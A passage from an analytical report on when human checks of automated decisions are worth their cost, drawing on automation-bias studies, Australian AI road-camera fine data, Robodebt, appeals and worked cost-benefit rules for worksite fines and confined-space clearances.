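Expertise gives only partial protection. In the knee study, the software misled each specialist about 1.6 times in 200 scans, and each clinician without specialist training 4.5 times. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as inexperienced ones but still missed over half. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors did better than crowdworkers when they saw only the AI's label, but the groups did not differ significantly when they saw only its written reasoning. Similarly, a safety officer with years of scaffold experience may notice when a system is wrong about a harness but accept a fluent, wrong account of what happened.

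The evidence on workload is mixed. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* cites several studies that link harder tasks to stronger over-reliance. In the prescribing experiment, however, students accepted false alerts most often in the simplest cases (65.8%) and less often in complex ones (51.7%). People may see less reason to double-check an easy case. In the knee study, non-specialists spent 16.1 seconds on each scan without AI and 8.9 seconds with it, so the software itself can shorten the check.

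None of these tasks closely resembles watching a dashboard all day. Norman Mackworth's research on wartime radar operators, published in 1948, found that people watching for faint, occasional signals began to miss more of them after about half an hour. This particularly affects a person on the loop, who may have nothing to do for most of a shift and then have to react quickly.

The rarity of errors may matter even more. Wolfe's volunteers were not professionals, but Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar effect among radiologists. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in test mammograms slipped into their normal work, where cancer is rare, but 12% in a session where half the mammograms showed cancer.

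This is a problem for anyone buying a more accurate camera system. If 70% of flags are correct, the reviewer sees a false one every few clips and has good reason to stay alert. If 99% are correct, the reviewer may approve a hundred clips for every false flag and is more likely to miss it. Fewer workers will be wrongly fined overall, but the reviewer will probably be less likely to catch the mistake for any one worker who is wrongly flagged. Wrongful clearances at the tank should be much rarer still. The software was wrong on about 9% of the readings in the knee study and 30% of the later mammograms, so these experiments may well overstate the share of errors people would catch at work.

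*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI that audits software for security flaws, cites research showing that people over-rely on a system less when they decide before seeing its answer. An entry supervisor could inspect the tank before opening the software's checklist. This is harder with fines. Even if the screen hides the words "no hard hat", the supervisor knows that the camera flagged the clip, unless someone has mixed in unflagged clips.

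Explanations have a less consistent record. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect, while the 2026 one found that people improved more with AI when it gave explanations. MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports on a clinical study in which explanations did not significantly offset the harm from biased predictions. *Trusting the Tool* suggests that results differ because explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. A box drawn around a bare head in an image is easy to check because the reviewer can look inside it. To check the explanation that "isolation is complete because valves 4 and 7 are shut", someone still has to walk to the valves.

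That walk gives the reviewer independent evidence, which I suspect matters more than any feature of the screen. Without such evidence, a reviewer can only judge whether the output looks plausible. Gaube and colleagues say that catching an error depends partly on how detectable it is. The radiologists had the actual mammogram and the students in the flight simulator had accurate instruments, but both groups made mistakes.

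People's incentives probably affect how carefully they check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and interface. People may therefore take more care when signing a permit that could lead to prosecution than they would in an experiment, though a supervisor under pressure to restart the plant has a reason to check less carefully.

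### From medical scans to site clips

A safety officer should find many clips easier to judge than a radiologist finds a mammogram. Most people can recognise a bare head, and someone who knows the site can see that a worker is in a rest shelter if the picture shows it. The officer is probably more accurate than the camera in such cases, and the 2024 meta-analysis found that combining people with automated systems worked best when the person was the more accurate of the two. I therefore expect an attentive officer to catch most obvious false flags, and more than the students in the prescribing experiment did.

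An officer will catch far fewer errors when the clip leaves out the relevant fact, such as who the worker is. Published catch rates for doctors can't be used to estimate how often a supervisor would notice a wrong name, because the doctors were reviewing evidence about the right patient.

Even the industrial experiments closest to this work use participants unlike the people who would do it. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) simulated the control room of a formaldehyde plant with four groups of 23 people, one of which had AI support. Most participants were chemical engineering students, and the average age was 25. The study is about predicting correct alarm responses from operators' behaviour, not about whether an experienced operator on a night shift would overrule a wrong recommendation.

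The medical catch rates are a poor guide to clearances and are probably too high. A doctor checking a scan knows where to look and can see the evidence, whereas an entry supervisor may have to discover that the gas tester never sampled the bottom of the tank. The prescribing and flight experiments are more relevant. In both, people with an aid found fewer of the problems it did not report than people without one.

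## What happened when automated fines were issued with and without human checks?

Road cameras provide the best public record of what happens to automated flags outside a laboratory. Australian states use them to fine people for holding a phone while driving or wearing a seatbelt incorrectly, and auditors and journalists have made public the kind of figures that private building sites rarely publish. People check almost all of these fines before they go out. The best evidence on penalties issued without such a check comes from Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used a formula to demand money from welfare recipients.

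Fines are easier to automate on roads than on worksites. Number plates identify the cars, the cameras view every car from a similar angle, and the seatbelt rule hardly changes from street to street. A driver can also challenge a fine in an independent court, whereas a scaffolder usually has to complain to a company that may decide whether to hire them again. Even with equally careful reviewers, a company fining workers would probably make more mistakes than a road agency and hear about fewer of them.

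### Queensland's cameras, stage by stage

The most complete figures come from the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* attributes the cameras it covers to a company called Acusensus. In 2024 the software made 208.4 million assessments, though one photograph can count twice, once for phones and once for seatbelts. Reviewers at the outside vendor then checked 2.7 million of these assessments, using images cropped to hide irrelevant details. They passed 137,000 possible offences to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two people review every case, and the office issued 114,000 fines.

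| Stage in 2024 | Number remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI assessments | 208.4 million | |
| Reviewed by the vendor's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviewed by the revenue office | 137,000 | 5.1% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% |

People therefore rejected about 96% of what the software sent them. The software may still be useful, because the state deliberately has people review many doubtful cases while the vendor improves the system's accuracy. If Queensland had turned every flag into a fine, it would have issued about 24 times as many fines. But an operator that dismissed its reviewers would probably raise the software's confidence threshold and issue far fewer than that. Reviewers clearly prevented many fines at Queensland's chosen setting, but we can't use these figures to predict how well a fully automatic version would perform.

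The figures also don't show how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong. The table counts mistaken and correct approvals alike, so it would look the same if 5% of the fines, or 5,700, were wrong. The total also includes fines that the state later withdrew. Some of the 23,000 cases that the revenue office rejected may have been real offences, since an officer may reject a case because the picture is too poor to prove it.

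Missed violations are even harder to count because the software filtered out more than 205 million assessments before any reviewer saw them, and the system deletes images in which it finds no offence. The transport department runs weekly audits comparing the AI's results with human assessments, but the audit report doesn't include their findings.

The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024) reports that consultants recommended in 2022 that the department analyse the accuracy of reviewers' decisions over time, but that nobody had done so two years later. In February 2025, a member of parliament asked the transport minister for the software's false positive and false negative rates and the share of fines that drivers had contested successfully. The minister gave no figures and referred the member to the Treasurer, according to the Queensland Parliament's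 *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025).

The auditor mainly criticised the department's governance. The transport department had not carried out the full ethical risk assessment that state policy had required since September 2024, so it didn't know whether it had identified all the risks. It also had no central list of the AI systems it used. The department accepted the recommendations and promised an assessment by the end of 2025, but said the cameras predated the policy. The minister, Brent Mickelberg, told reporters that existing arrangements were "well-positioned to manage ethical risks", according to the motoring site WhichCar. The auditor had used almost the same words but added that the department still needed to confirm that the arrangements worked.

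### New South Wales and Victoria

In New South Wales, software flagged 85,328 possible seatbelt offences in the first year of enforcement and the state issued 72,104 fines, according to Collis (2026) in *AI road cameras rake in $100m as drivers fight fines*. Reviewers therefore rejected 15.5% of the flags. These figures need some caution. Collis attributes them to parliamentary data without naming the document, and the same article reports more than 126,000 seatbelt fines for 2024–25, which was also the first year of enforcement, so the two totals can't measure the same thing.

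It is also suspicious that about 85% of flags became fines in New South Wales, compared with 4% in Queensland. The New South Wales software may be far more selective, but it's also possible that the state starts counting after an initial human check, since 83% of the cases that reached Queensland's last stage passed it. A refinery comparing two suppliers' precision figures would need to know whether each supplier counts flags before or after human checks, because a supplier whose staff remove the worst flags first will appear to have much better software.

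WhichCar reports that the New South Wales transport agency has proposed issuing penalty notices automatically from photographs, without human review, although the proposal had not yet gone to the government. Each seatbelt offence brings a A$423 fine and three demerit points, according to the NSW Government's *Buckle up*. If the 13,224 rejected flags had all become fines, drivers would have owed about A$5.6 million more. Some of those drivers would have deserved the fine, but others might have lost their licences because the system misread a shadow on a shirt.

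Victoria has a more elaborate process for checking images. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026) reports that of every 1,000 vehicles photographed between July 2023 and September 2025, the software sent 147 to human reviewers. The reviewers passed seven to the police, who issued six fines. As in Queensland, people rejected about 96% of what the software sent them, counting rejections by both reviewers and police.

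At the contractor, Jenoptik, one employee first checks each image. A team leader then checks that the camera session was valid, for example that the camera stood in the right place. Next, two employees assess the image separately, and a team leader decides if they disagree. Doubtful cases go to the police, who make the final decision on every fine. Staff may reject an image when they can't tell whether the driver is holding a phone or something else, such as a wallet. Police and Jenoptik also meet to review trends in doubtful images, and Jenoptik uses the police decisions to improve its procedures.

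The separate check on the session would be useful at the refinery. A reviewer can't tell from the scaffolder's bare head whether the software has the wrong boundary for the hard hat zone, but one person could check that boundary for a whole batch of flags.

The Victorian Auditor-General's Office concluded that Victoria's process works as intended and reduces the risk of incorrect fines. This is decent evidence that the checks take place, but weaker evidence that they catch mistakes. The office's listed methods include document reviews, interviews, demonstrations and watching staff at work, but it does not mention re-examining a sample of fines. It also found that the justice department relied on Jenoptik's data for some performance measures without verifying them, which the department agreed to start doing.

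Victoria's police have a reason to issue fines carefully, because they bear the cost and risk of a court case if a driver contests one. A refinery that charges a scaffolding firm for a missing hard hat rarely faces a similar cost.

### New York's mistaken bus tickets

Human checks can let thousands of wrong penalties through, as happened in New York. Cameras on the city's buses photograph vehicles that block bus lanes and stops, and people are supposed to review the evidence before the city sends a ticket. In 2024 it emerged that the system had produced roughly 3,800 mistaken tickets, some for legally parked cars. The transit authority cancelled them.

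The reported cause was a programming error affecting particular bus routes. If so, the cameras may have photographed the cars correctly while the software applied the wrong rule to the street. A reviewer who saw a clear picture of a car parked on a street labelled as a no-parking zone would have had little reason to object. There doesn't seem to be a detailed public account of what the reviewers saw, so this explanation is only likely. The scaffolder's false flag from the rest shelter, and every other false flag from there, would pass review in the same way if the reviewer's screen labelled the shelter as a hard hat zone.

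### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, paid benefits according to what people earned each fortnight. Before 2015, when tax records suggested that someone had earned more than they reported, a compliance officer would usually investigate, for example by asking the employer for payroll records. From 2015 the government moved most of this work online, under the scheme known as Robodebt. The system compared tax records with reported earnings and asked the person to explain any difference. If they didn't reply or couldn't produce the evidence, it divided their annual income evenly across the period they had worked, often the whole year, and calculated a debt from the averages.

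Averaging fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman has no job for the first half of the year and correctly claims benefits, then earns A$26,000 in the second half. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights of the year, at A$1,000 each. She would appear to have earned A$13,000 while on benefits, when she had earned nothing, and would receive a demand for money she didn't owe.

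Removing most of the human work allowed the government to send far more demands, and cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging a woman's income was invalid because the averages did not prove what she had earned in any fortnight. It later agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation, which the court approved in 2021. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had received legal advice casting doubt on the scheme before it began, and that ministers and senior officials had failed to stop it. In 2025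 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

When the government removed the human check under Robodebt, it also adopted an unlawful method on a large scale and shifted the job of finding evidence from its own staff to the public, so Robodebt is not a clean test of removing the check alone. Having an officer approve each averaged debt at a glance would not have made the debts any more lawful. The valuable part of the old check was the payroll records, which could show that the woman had earned nothing in the first half of the year.

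Refunds didn't undo all the harm either. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. A hard hat charge is much smaller than most of these debts, but refunding it may not undo all the harm it caused.

Australia still has no general law requiring human oversight of such decisions. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* describes a 2026 bill by Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, that would introduce one for federal agencies. Chaney says in *ADM Bill 2026* (2026) that it would require human oversight and a power to override high-risk decisions, and a fast right to review.

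### Can an appeal replace the check?

Handling appeals takes less work than checking every fine before it is issued, because someone reviews only the disputed fines. Appeals work as well as prior checks only if the people who were wrongly fined are the ones who complain.

Western Australia has the most detailed figures. Between October 2025 and April 2026, it issued 53,890 seatbelt fines, and 3,381 drivers asked for a review, according to WhichCar. The state cancelled 2,043 fines, or about 60% of the number of requests. The road safety minister, Reece Whitby, said the state had waived fines for people caught several times in quick succession before they knew about the cameras (quoted in Smy, *State waives over $1 million in fines from AI-assisted road safety cameras*). If he is right, many of the cancelled fines were correct and the state waived them out of leniency, although headlines treated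 the cancellations as a sign that the cameras were unreliable.

AAP's *AI camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* reports that Whitby instead said the state had withdrawn less than 4% of all seatbelt fines. This isn't an error rate either, because about 94% of the fines never went to review. Some drivers who didn't seek a review knew they were guilty, while others may have paid a wrongful fine because disputing it was too much trouble. The number of withdrawals depends on who complains and how generous the reviewer is, as well as on how many fines are wrong.

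In a later count reported by WhichCar, drivers had overturned about 5,700 of the state's more than 81,000 seatbelt fines, or 7%. Police had also dropped hundreds of cases because they struggled to prove that drivers knew their passengers weren't properly belted. The same difficulty could affect many similar fines, but it helped only the people who had refused to pay. In *AI Camera Fines Dropped* (2026), a critic of the state government complained that drivers who had paid were watching others escape identical fines. An official in another Australian state told reporters that a fine counts as settled once someone has paid it.

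Robodebt had the same defect on a larger scale. Some people appealed to a tribunal, which repeatedly ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish those decisions, and the government neither challenged them in a higher court nor stopped averaging. Each successful appeal cancelled one person's debt while the system kept producing others. If the scaffolder wins an appeal because the refinery's software had the wrong zone boundary, the refinery needs to find everyone else it has fined in that zone, including those who paid.

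The burden of proof also matters. In a New South Wales court, the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the picture shows a phone, as a defence lawyer explains to Collis. The prosecution can fail to do this even when the software has read the picture correctly. *Man wins seatbelt fine court battle as AI traffic cameras face scrutiny* (McArthur, 2026) reports that a Queensland magistrate dismissed a driver's fine after his passenger had slipped the belt under his arm during the trip. Under Robodebt, by contrast, people had to find payslips, sometimes years old, to show that they owed nothing.

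Without special rules, a scaffolder's position is closer to that of the Robodebt recipients. The refinery holds the video and the zone map, and also decides the appeal. A fair procedure would at least give the scaffolder the clip and make the refinery show that the rule applied at that spot. The notice would also have to arrive quickly. In Queensland's first 13 months of camera enforcement, 43% of seatbelt notices went out within seven days of the offence, according to figures given to the Queensland Parliament. A driver can tolerate a week's delay, but a week is a third of a three-week shutdown, and the rest shelter may be gone by then.

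Systems also differ in whether the penalty takes effect during an appeal. Drivers in New South Wales who want a court hearing must choose it without paying the fine first, so they keep the money until the court decides. Centrelink, by contrast, could recover Robodebt money from later benefits and tax refunds. A refinery could delay every contested charge and penalty point until someone had reviewed the case. For workers who object, this would be very close to prior verification, because a person would decide before the penalty took effect. Workers who are afraid to object, or who never see the notice, would still get no check.

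None of the operators that have published results from worksite systems, including those in Hong Kong, China and the Moscow region, has reported how many camera-based penalties it later reversed, so nobody can tell whether appeals catch most mistakes or hardly any. A low number of reversals at a site would also be ambiguous, because it could mean either that the fines were accurate or that workers were afraid to appeal.

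I think appeals can reasonably replace a prior human check for a small charge if the company suspends the charge during the appeal, shares the evidence and applies what it learns to similar cases. Appeals are a poor substitute when the penalty is a site ban or lost wages, because the worker may need the money before anyone hears the appeal.

Appeals can't replace the check on a clearance, because a crew wrongly cleared to enter a tank has no reason to appeal. Robodebt's formula treated the lack of an answer as confirmation that the debt was real. Permit software would make the same mistake, with people inside the tank, if it treated a blank isolation entry as confirmation that a valve was closed.

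## When is a human check worth its cost and delay?

A human check is worth making when the harm it prevents outweighs the staff time it takes and the delay and new mistakes it causes. Whether a fine is worth checking depends mostly on how often the flags are wrong. Wrong clearances are much rarer, but one can kill several people. The site figures and dollar amounts in this section are invented, except where they come from a named work.

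### A day of flags at the refinery

Suppose the refinery's cameras make 10,000 observations of workers a day, and 2% of the observations show a real violation. The system catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other observations. It therefore flags 190 of the 200 violations and 98 of the 9,800 observations without one. Of the 288 flags, 190 are correct, so the precision is 66%.

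A third of the fines are wrong even though the system wrongly flags only 1% of compliant cases, because compliant cases outnumber violations by 49 to 1. A manager who hears the 1% figure probably won't expect so many wrong fines.

Precision gets worse as the site gets safer. If violations fall to 0.2% of observations, the same system flags 19 real violations and about 100 false ones, so its precision drops to 16%. A supplier's trial on a careless site can therefore show much higher precision than the system will have on a careful one.

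The next table shows what two reviewers would do with the original 288 flags. Both mistakenly remove 5% of the true flags, but one removes 40% of the false flags and the other 90%.

| Review | Correct fines per day | Wrongful fines per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 98 | 66% |
| Removes 40% of false flags | 180.5 | 58.8 | 75% |
| Removes 90% of false flags | 180.5 | 9.8 | 95% |

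The 40% reviewer is closer to most of the published catch rates, although those come mainly from medicine.

At a minute each, each day's flags take 4.8 hours to review. If the supervisor can spare only two hours a day, the backlog grows by 168 flags a day and passes 3,500 by the end of a three-week shutdown. The supervisor could keep up by spending 25 seconds on each clip, but would then probably catch fewer false flags.

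### A rule for fines

Let p be the chance that a flag is right, L the harm of a wrongful fine, and B the value of a correct fine, which comes mainly from deterring later violations. If the refinery issues every fine without a human check, the average flag is worth pB − (1 − p)L.

Now add a reviewer who catches a share d of the false flags and drops a share m of the true ones, at a cost of c per flag in time and delay. The average flag is then worth p(1 − m)B − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c. Subtracting the first amount from the second shows that the refinery should check when

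(1 − p)dL > c + pmB

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents. The right side is the cost of the check plus the value of the correct fines the reviewer loses. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the same comparison to software that reads financial documents, weighing the loss from accepting an output automatically against the cost of review and the errors that remain after it.

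Suppose a wrongful fine does $100 of harm, a correct one is worth $50, and a minute of the supervisor's time costs $1. If 66% of fines are correct, a reviewer who catches 90% of the wrongful ones prevents an average of about $31 of harm per fine checked, and one who catches 40% prevents about $14. The check costs under $3 per fine in both cases, so even the weaker reviewer is well worth the money.

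With the same numbers, unchecked fines would lose about $1 per flag, because the harm from wrongful fines slightly outweighs the value of correct ones. The rule only compares checked fines with unchecked ones, so the refinery should also consider whether issuing no fines would be better.

With these values, checking stops being worthwhile once precision exceeds about 96% for the better reviewer and 92% for the weaker one. But people tend to miss errors more often when errors are rare, so a better camera leaves fewer errors to catch and also tends to lower the share that the reviewer catches. If precision rises from 66% to 95% and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 60%, the harm prevented per flag falls from about $31 to $3.

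L should include only the harm that remains after any appeal. If the refinery suspends a disputed charge and refunds it promptly, L may be little more than the worker's wasted time. If the penalty is a three-week site ban, L might be $5,000. A ten-minute check costing $10 would then be worthwhile even for a flag with a 99% chance of being right. With the better reviewer, the check would prevent about $45 of expected harm.

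### A rule for clearances

For a clearance, let q be the chance that a job is unsafe although the software would clear it, and H the average loss if it goes ahead. A supervisor catches a share k of these unsafe jobs, at a cost of c per check. The supervisor also wrongly refuses a share w of the safe jobs, each at a cost of R. The refinery should check when

qkH > c + (1 − q)wR

Suppose one job in 10,000 is unsafe, the supervisor catches half of those, and each unsafe job that goes ahead causes a loss of $10 million, which is of the same order as the value US agencies place on preventing one death. The average loss prevented per check is 0.0001 × 0.5 × $10,000,000, or $500. Before counting wrongful refusals, the refinery can justify spending up to $500 on every check, even though 9,999 jobs in 10,000 are safe.

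An unchecked fine in the earlier example is 3,400 times as likely to be wrong as this clearance, but the expected harm per decision is about $34 for the fine and $1,000 for the clearance.

Wrongful refusals can use up much of the $500. If the supervisor wrongly refuses 1% of safe jobs, and each refusal costs $20,000 in idle crews and delayed production, that adds $200 per check and leaves $300 for the check itself. At 3%, these refusals cost $600 per check, so the check is no longer worthwhile on these numbers. The cost of a refusal depends partly on how quickly somebody can resolve it. Asking for a fresh gas test costs the refinery much less than sending the crew home.

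The answer also depends heavily on H, which is the average over all unsafe entries, including those where nobody is hurt. If only one unsafe entry in ten leads to a death, and nobody else is harmed, H is $1 million and the limit falls to $50, which is less than the $100 it might cost to walk to the tank and back while five cleaners wait. However, tank accidents often kill more than one person because colleagues climb in to help, which raises H.

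The true rate of unsafe jobs, q, is also hard to know. If it were one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the original limit would be $5,000, and few sites have enough records to tell these rates apart.

### When both checks miss the same thing

Suppose the permit software misses 2% of unsafe jobs and a supervisor working alone would miss 5%. If their errors are unrelated, they would both miss only 0.1% of unsafe jobs (0.02 × 0.05). But if the supervisor relies on the same valve log as the software, one wrong entry can cause both to miss the same job. If the supervisor misses half of the jobs that the software missed, they would both miss 1% of unsafe jobs, ten times as many. A correlation of only 0.3 between their errors would produce that rate.

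For this reason, k in the clearance rule has to be the supervisor's catch rate on unsafe jobs that the software has passed. The supervisor in this example catches 95% of all unsafe jobs. If the supervisor's errors were unrelated to the software's, the same rate would apply to the unsafe jobs that the software passed, and the refinery could justify spending $950 per check. The $500 limit is based on a catch rate of only 50% on those jobs.

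Hospitals have long used second checks that are not independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses followed the double-checking rule more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse. These checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

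*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where two nurses had to sign for each medicine. The researchers called the second check "performative at best". One nurse asked why they should repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. The question is reasonable, since most repeated checks find nothing, but the same reasoning could let a wrong dose pass several times.

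The wider evidence on double-checking is inconclusive. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking produces fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies in that review didn't establish whether the second check was independent, so they can't show what an independent check would achieve.

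A second AI model would be a cheaper checker for a refinery than a supervisor, but it may repeat the first model's mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when the models it tested got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

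Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both find that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. These results come from language models, so two camera systems might share fewer mistakes. But if both learned from similar photographs, they could easily mistake the same grey hood for a bare head.

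People can also give too much weight to a second opinion that is based on evidence they already have. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect. For example, a supervisor who has read in the log that valve 4 is shut may become more confident when the software reports that isolation is complete, even though the software only read the same log. In the paper's mathematical model, a weak AI that shares a moderate amount of a person's information can make that person's decisions worse than they would be without it.

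There is also no general formula for combining the two judgements. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers fixed rules that turn several probability estimates into a yes-or-no answer. It proves that such a rule is guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate participant only if it essentially always follows the same participant. A site can do better, but it needs data on when its supervisor and its software make mistakes.

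### Sending only the uncertain cases to a person

Many sites will not want to review every flag. In selective prediction, an idea that dates from the 1950s, the software acts alone when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases to a person.

Suppose 150 of the refinery's 288 daily flags score above the threshold, and 147 of those are correct. The refinery issues those 150 fines automatically and sends the other 138 flags to the better reviewer, who needs 2.3 hours instead of 4.8. It then issues about 12.5 wrongful fines a day, compared with 9.8 under full review. It also issues about seven more correct fines, because the reviewer has fewer correct flags to reject by mistake. About three more wrongful fines a day might be an acceptable trade for halving the review time if the fines are small and the appeal process is good.

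*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) uses two thresholds. The software rejects cases below the lower one, accepts cases above the upper one and sends those in between to a person. If wrongly accepting a case is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, a review is most valuable when the software is 50% sure, because its best guess is then most likely to be wrong. In the paper's simulations, further review brought diminishing returns.

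At the refinery, a wrongful fine does $100 of harm and a missed one loses $50. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) calculates the best single cut-off as the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of both errors. For these fines, that is 100/150, or 67%. A supervisor with only two hours to check flags should therefore start with those that have about a 67% chance of being right.

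Muric and Minton assume that the reviewer never makes mistakes and that the scores are calibrated, meaning that flags scored at 0.7 are right 70% of the time. A camera's raw confidence scores may not be calibrated, so the site would first have to check a sample of flags at each score level.

### Guarantees and confident errors

Some selective systems come with a statistical guarantee. The method in Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lets the user choose a maximum error rate, then sets the threshold using a sample of cases with known answers. On a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, it guaranteed an error rate below 1% with 99.9% probability, while the software decided 78% of cases by itself.

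The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source as the sample and that cases are independent of each other. Neither assumption is very likely to hold on a site that changes every week and where one scaffolder may appear in fifty clips.

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that automated decisions can become less precise when the mix of cases changes. They tested software that sorts requests to a virtual assistant, aiming for 90% precision on the requests it handled by itself. When requests that fitted none of its categories rose to 30% of the total, precision fell to 75.3%. Adjusting for the new mix restored precision, but the software then handled fewer than half of the requests by itself.

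A change in the right answer is harder to correct for if the inputs still look the same. At the refinery, this would happen if a manager moved the boundary of the hard hat zone and nobody updated the software. The pictures would look the same, so the confidence scores would not reveal the change. In Priye and colleagues' tests, monitoring 2,000 cases detected a small change of this kind only 11.3% of the time.

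Image models can also make confident mistakes when images are poor. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial photographs and added simulated cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models' confidence was still high enough for them to accept nearly every case. One correction method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Steam or dust in front of a refinery camera could have a similar effect to cloud.

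*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes such systems as "over-confidently wrong". Its tests included cancer images from a different hospital system than the training images, a change comparable to moving a camera system to a new site.

The system can make a confident error even when the picture is clear. A camera can clearly show a bare head in the rest shelter, so the false flag gets a high score. If 40 of the day's 98 false flags came from the shelter, then under selective review, all 40 workers could be fined without anyone seeing the clips.

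Learning to defer tries to improve on a simple confidence threshold. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) explains that these methods usually also predict how well the human expert who takes over would do. If steam hides the worker's head, the software might therefore decide an uncertain clip itself instead of sending it to the supervisor, who can't see the head either. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer in 2018.

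To do this, the software needs a record of the supervisor's past decisions and the correct answers. The supervisor's accuracy may also change during a shift, but existing methods assume it is constant, as Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their version accounts for accumulated workload, and it did better than standard methods on several datasets.

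Sending cases to people can improve accuracy very little. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared a small OpenAI model with more than 420 online participants on questions about knowledge, long texts and deception. Choosing between the model's and the participants' answers according to confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to only 69.3%. The model was about equally confident when right and when wrong, and people could correct it on only 8.9% of the questions. These participants were less accurate than the model on most of the tests, so a safety officer who knows the site should have more to add than they did.

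Selective review makes much less sense for clearances. Permit software will give its lowest confidence scores to incomplete files and its highest to complete ones, whether or not the entries are true. If a site sent only low-confidence permits to a supervisor, the supervisor would spend time on jobs that the software could safely stop by itself.

### Auditing the decisions nobody checked

When decisions take effect without a check, a site can audit a random sample of them afterwards. The sample has to be random because the cases people complain about are not typical. Auditing unflagged footage for missed violations takes a lot of work. In the refinery example, the cameras miss ten violations among 9,712 unflagged observations, so a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 73% of the time.

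Small audits can roughly estimate how often fines are wrong. If the refinery audits 100 fines and finds five wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 2% and 11%. That is precise enough to show that the fines have a problem, but not to tell whether a new camera has reduced errors from 5% to 4%.

If an audit of n random cases finds no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because, if the true error rate is e, the chance that all n cases are correct is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/e. The refinery therefore needs about 30 error-free cases to show that fewer than one fine in ten is wrong, and about 30,000 to show that fewer than one clearance in 10,000 is wrong. If the audit finds one error among the clearances, the refinery needs about 47,000 cases to show the same.

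A refinery that issues 20 permits a day would need more than four years to collect 30,000. It could combine its records with those of other sites, but only if they use the same software and follow similar procedures. The auditor would also have to catch every error. If the auditor notices only half of them, finding none in 30,000 cases would show only that the error rate is below two in 10,000.

Auditing the individual steps is more practical. About 300 error-free valve inspections would show that fewer than one isolation entry in 100 is wrong, and a similar number of gas meter tests would do the same for faulty readings. However, the refinery can't multiply these rates to estimate how often both fail unless the failures are unrelated, and a rushed shift could easily cause both.

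Separate guarantees for different parts of a site need more data. Priye and colleagues calculate the sample needed for an 80% chance of certifying 90% precision when the true error rate is 5%. A single group needs 179 cases, but with 50 groups, each needs 450. If the true error rate is 9%, closer to the 10% limit, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407. A refinery could probably certify its cameras as a whole but not all 50 zones separately, so it could miss errors caused by a badly drawn boundary in one zone.

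An AI auditor would check more cases for the same money, but people would still have to measure how often it is wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) works out when using an AI auditor saves money overall. If the AI auditor's accuracy is too uncertain, having people do the whole audit is cheaper, however expensive their time is.

There is also little evidence yet on how well such monitoring works in practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies on monitoring and governing AI systems in use. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them under realistic working conditions.

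### What the dollar values leave out

Both rules add up everyone's gains and losses, but the people who decide don't bear all of them. The refinery pays for the reviewer and benefits from the correct fines, while the scaffolder bears most of the harm of a wrongful one. If the refinery counts only its own costs, L is close to zero and a check will never be worthwhile under the rule. The refinery may even gain from a wrongful fine if it keeps the money. Someone who represents the workers should therefore help set L.

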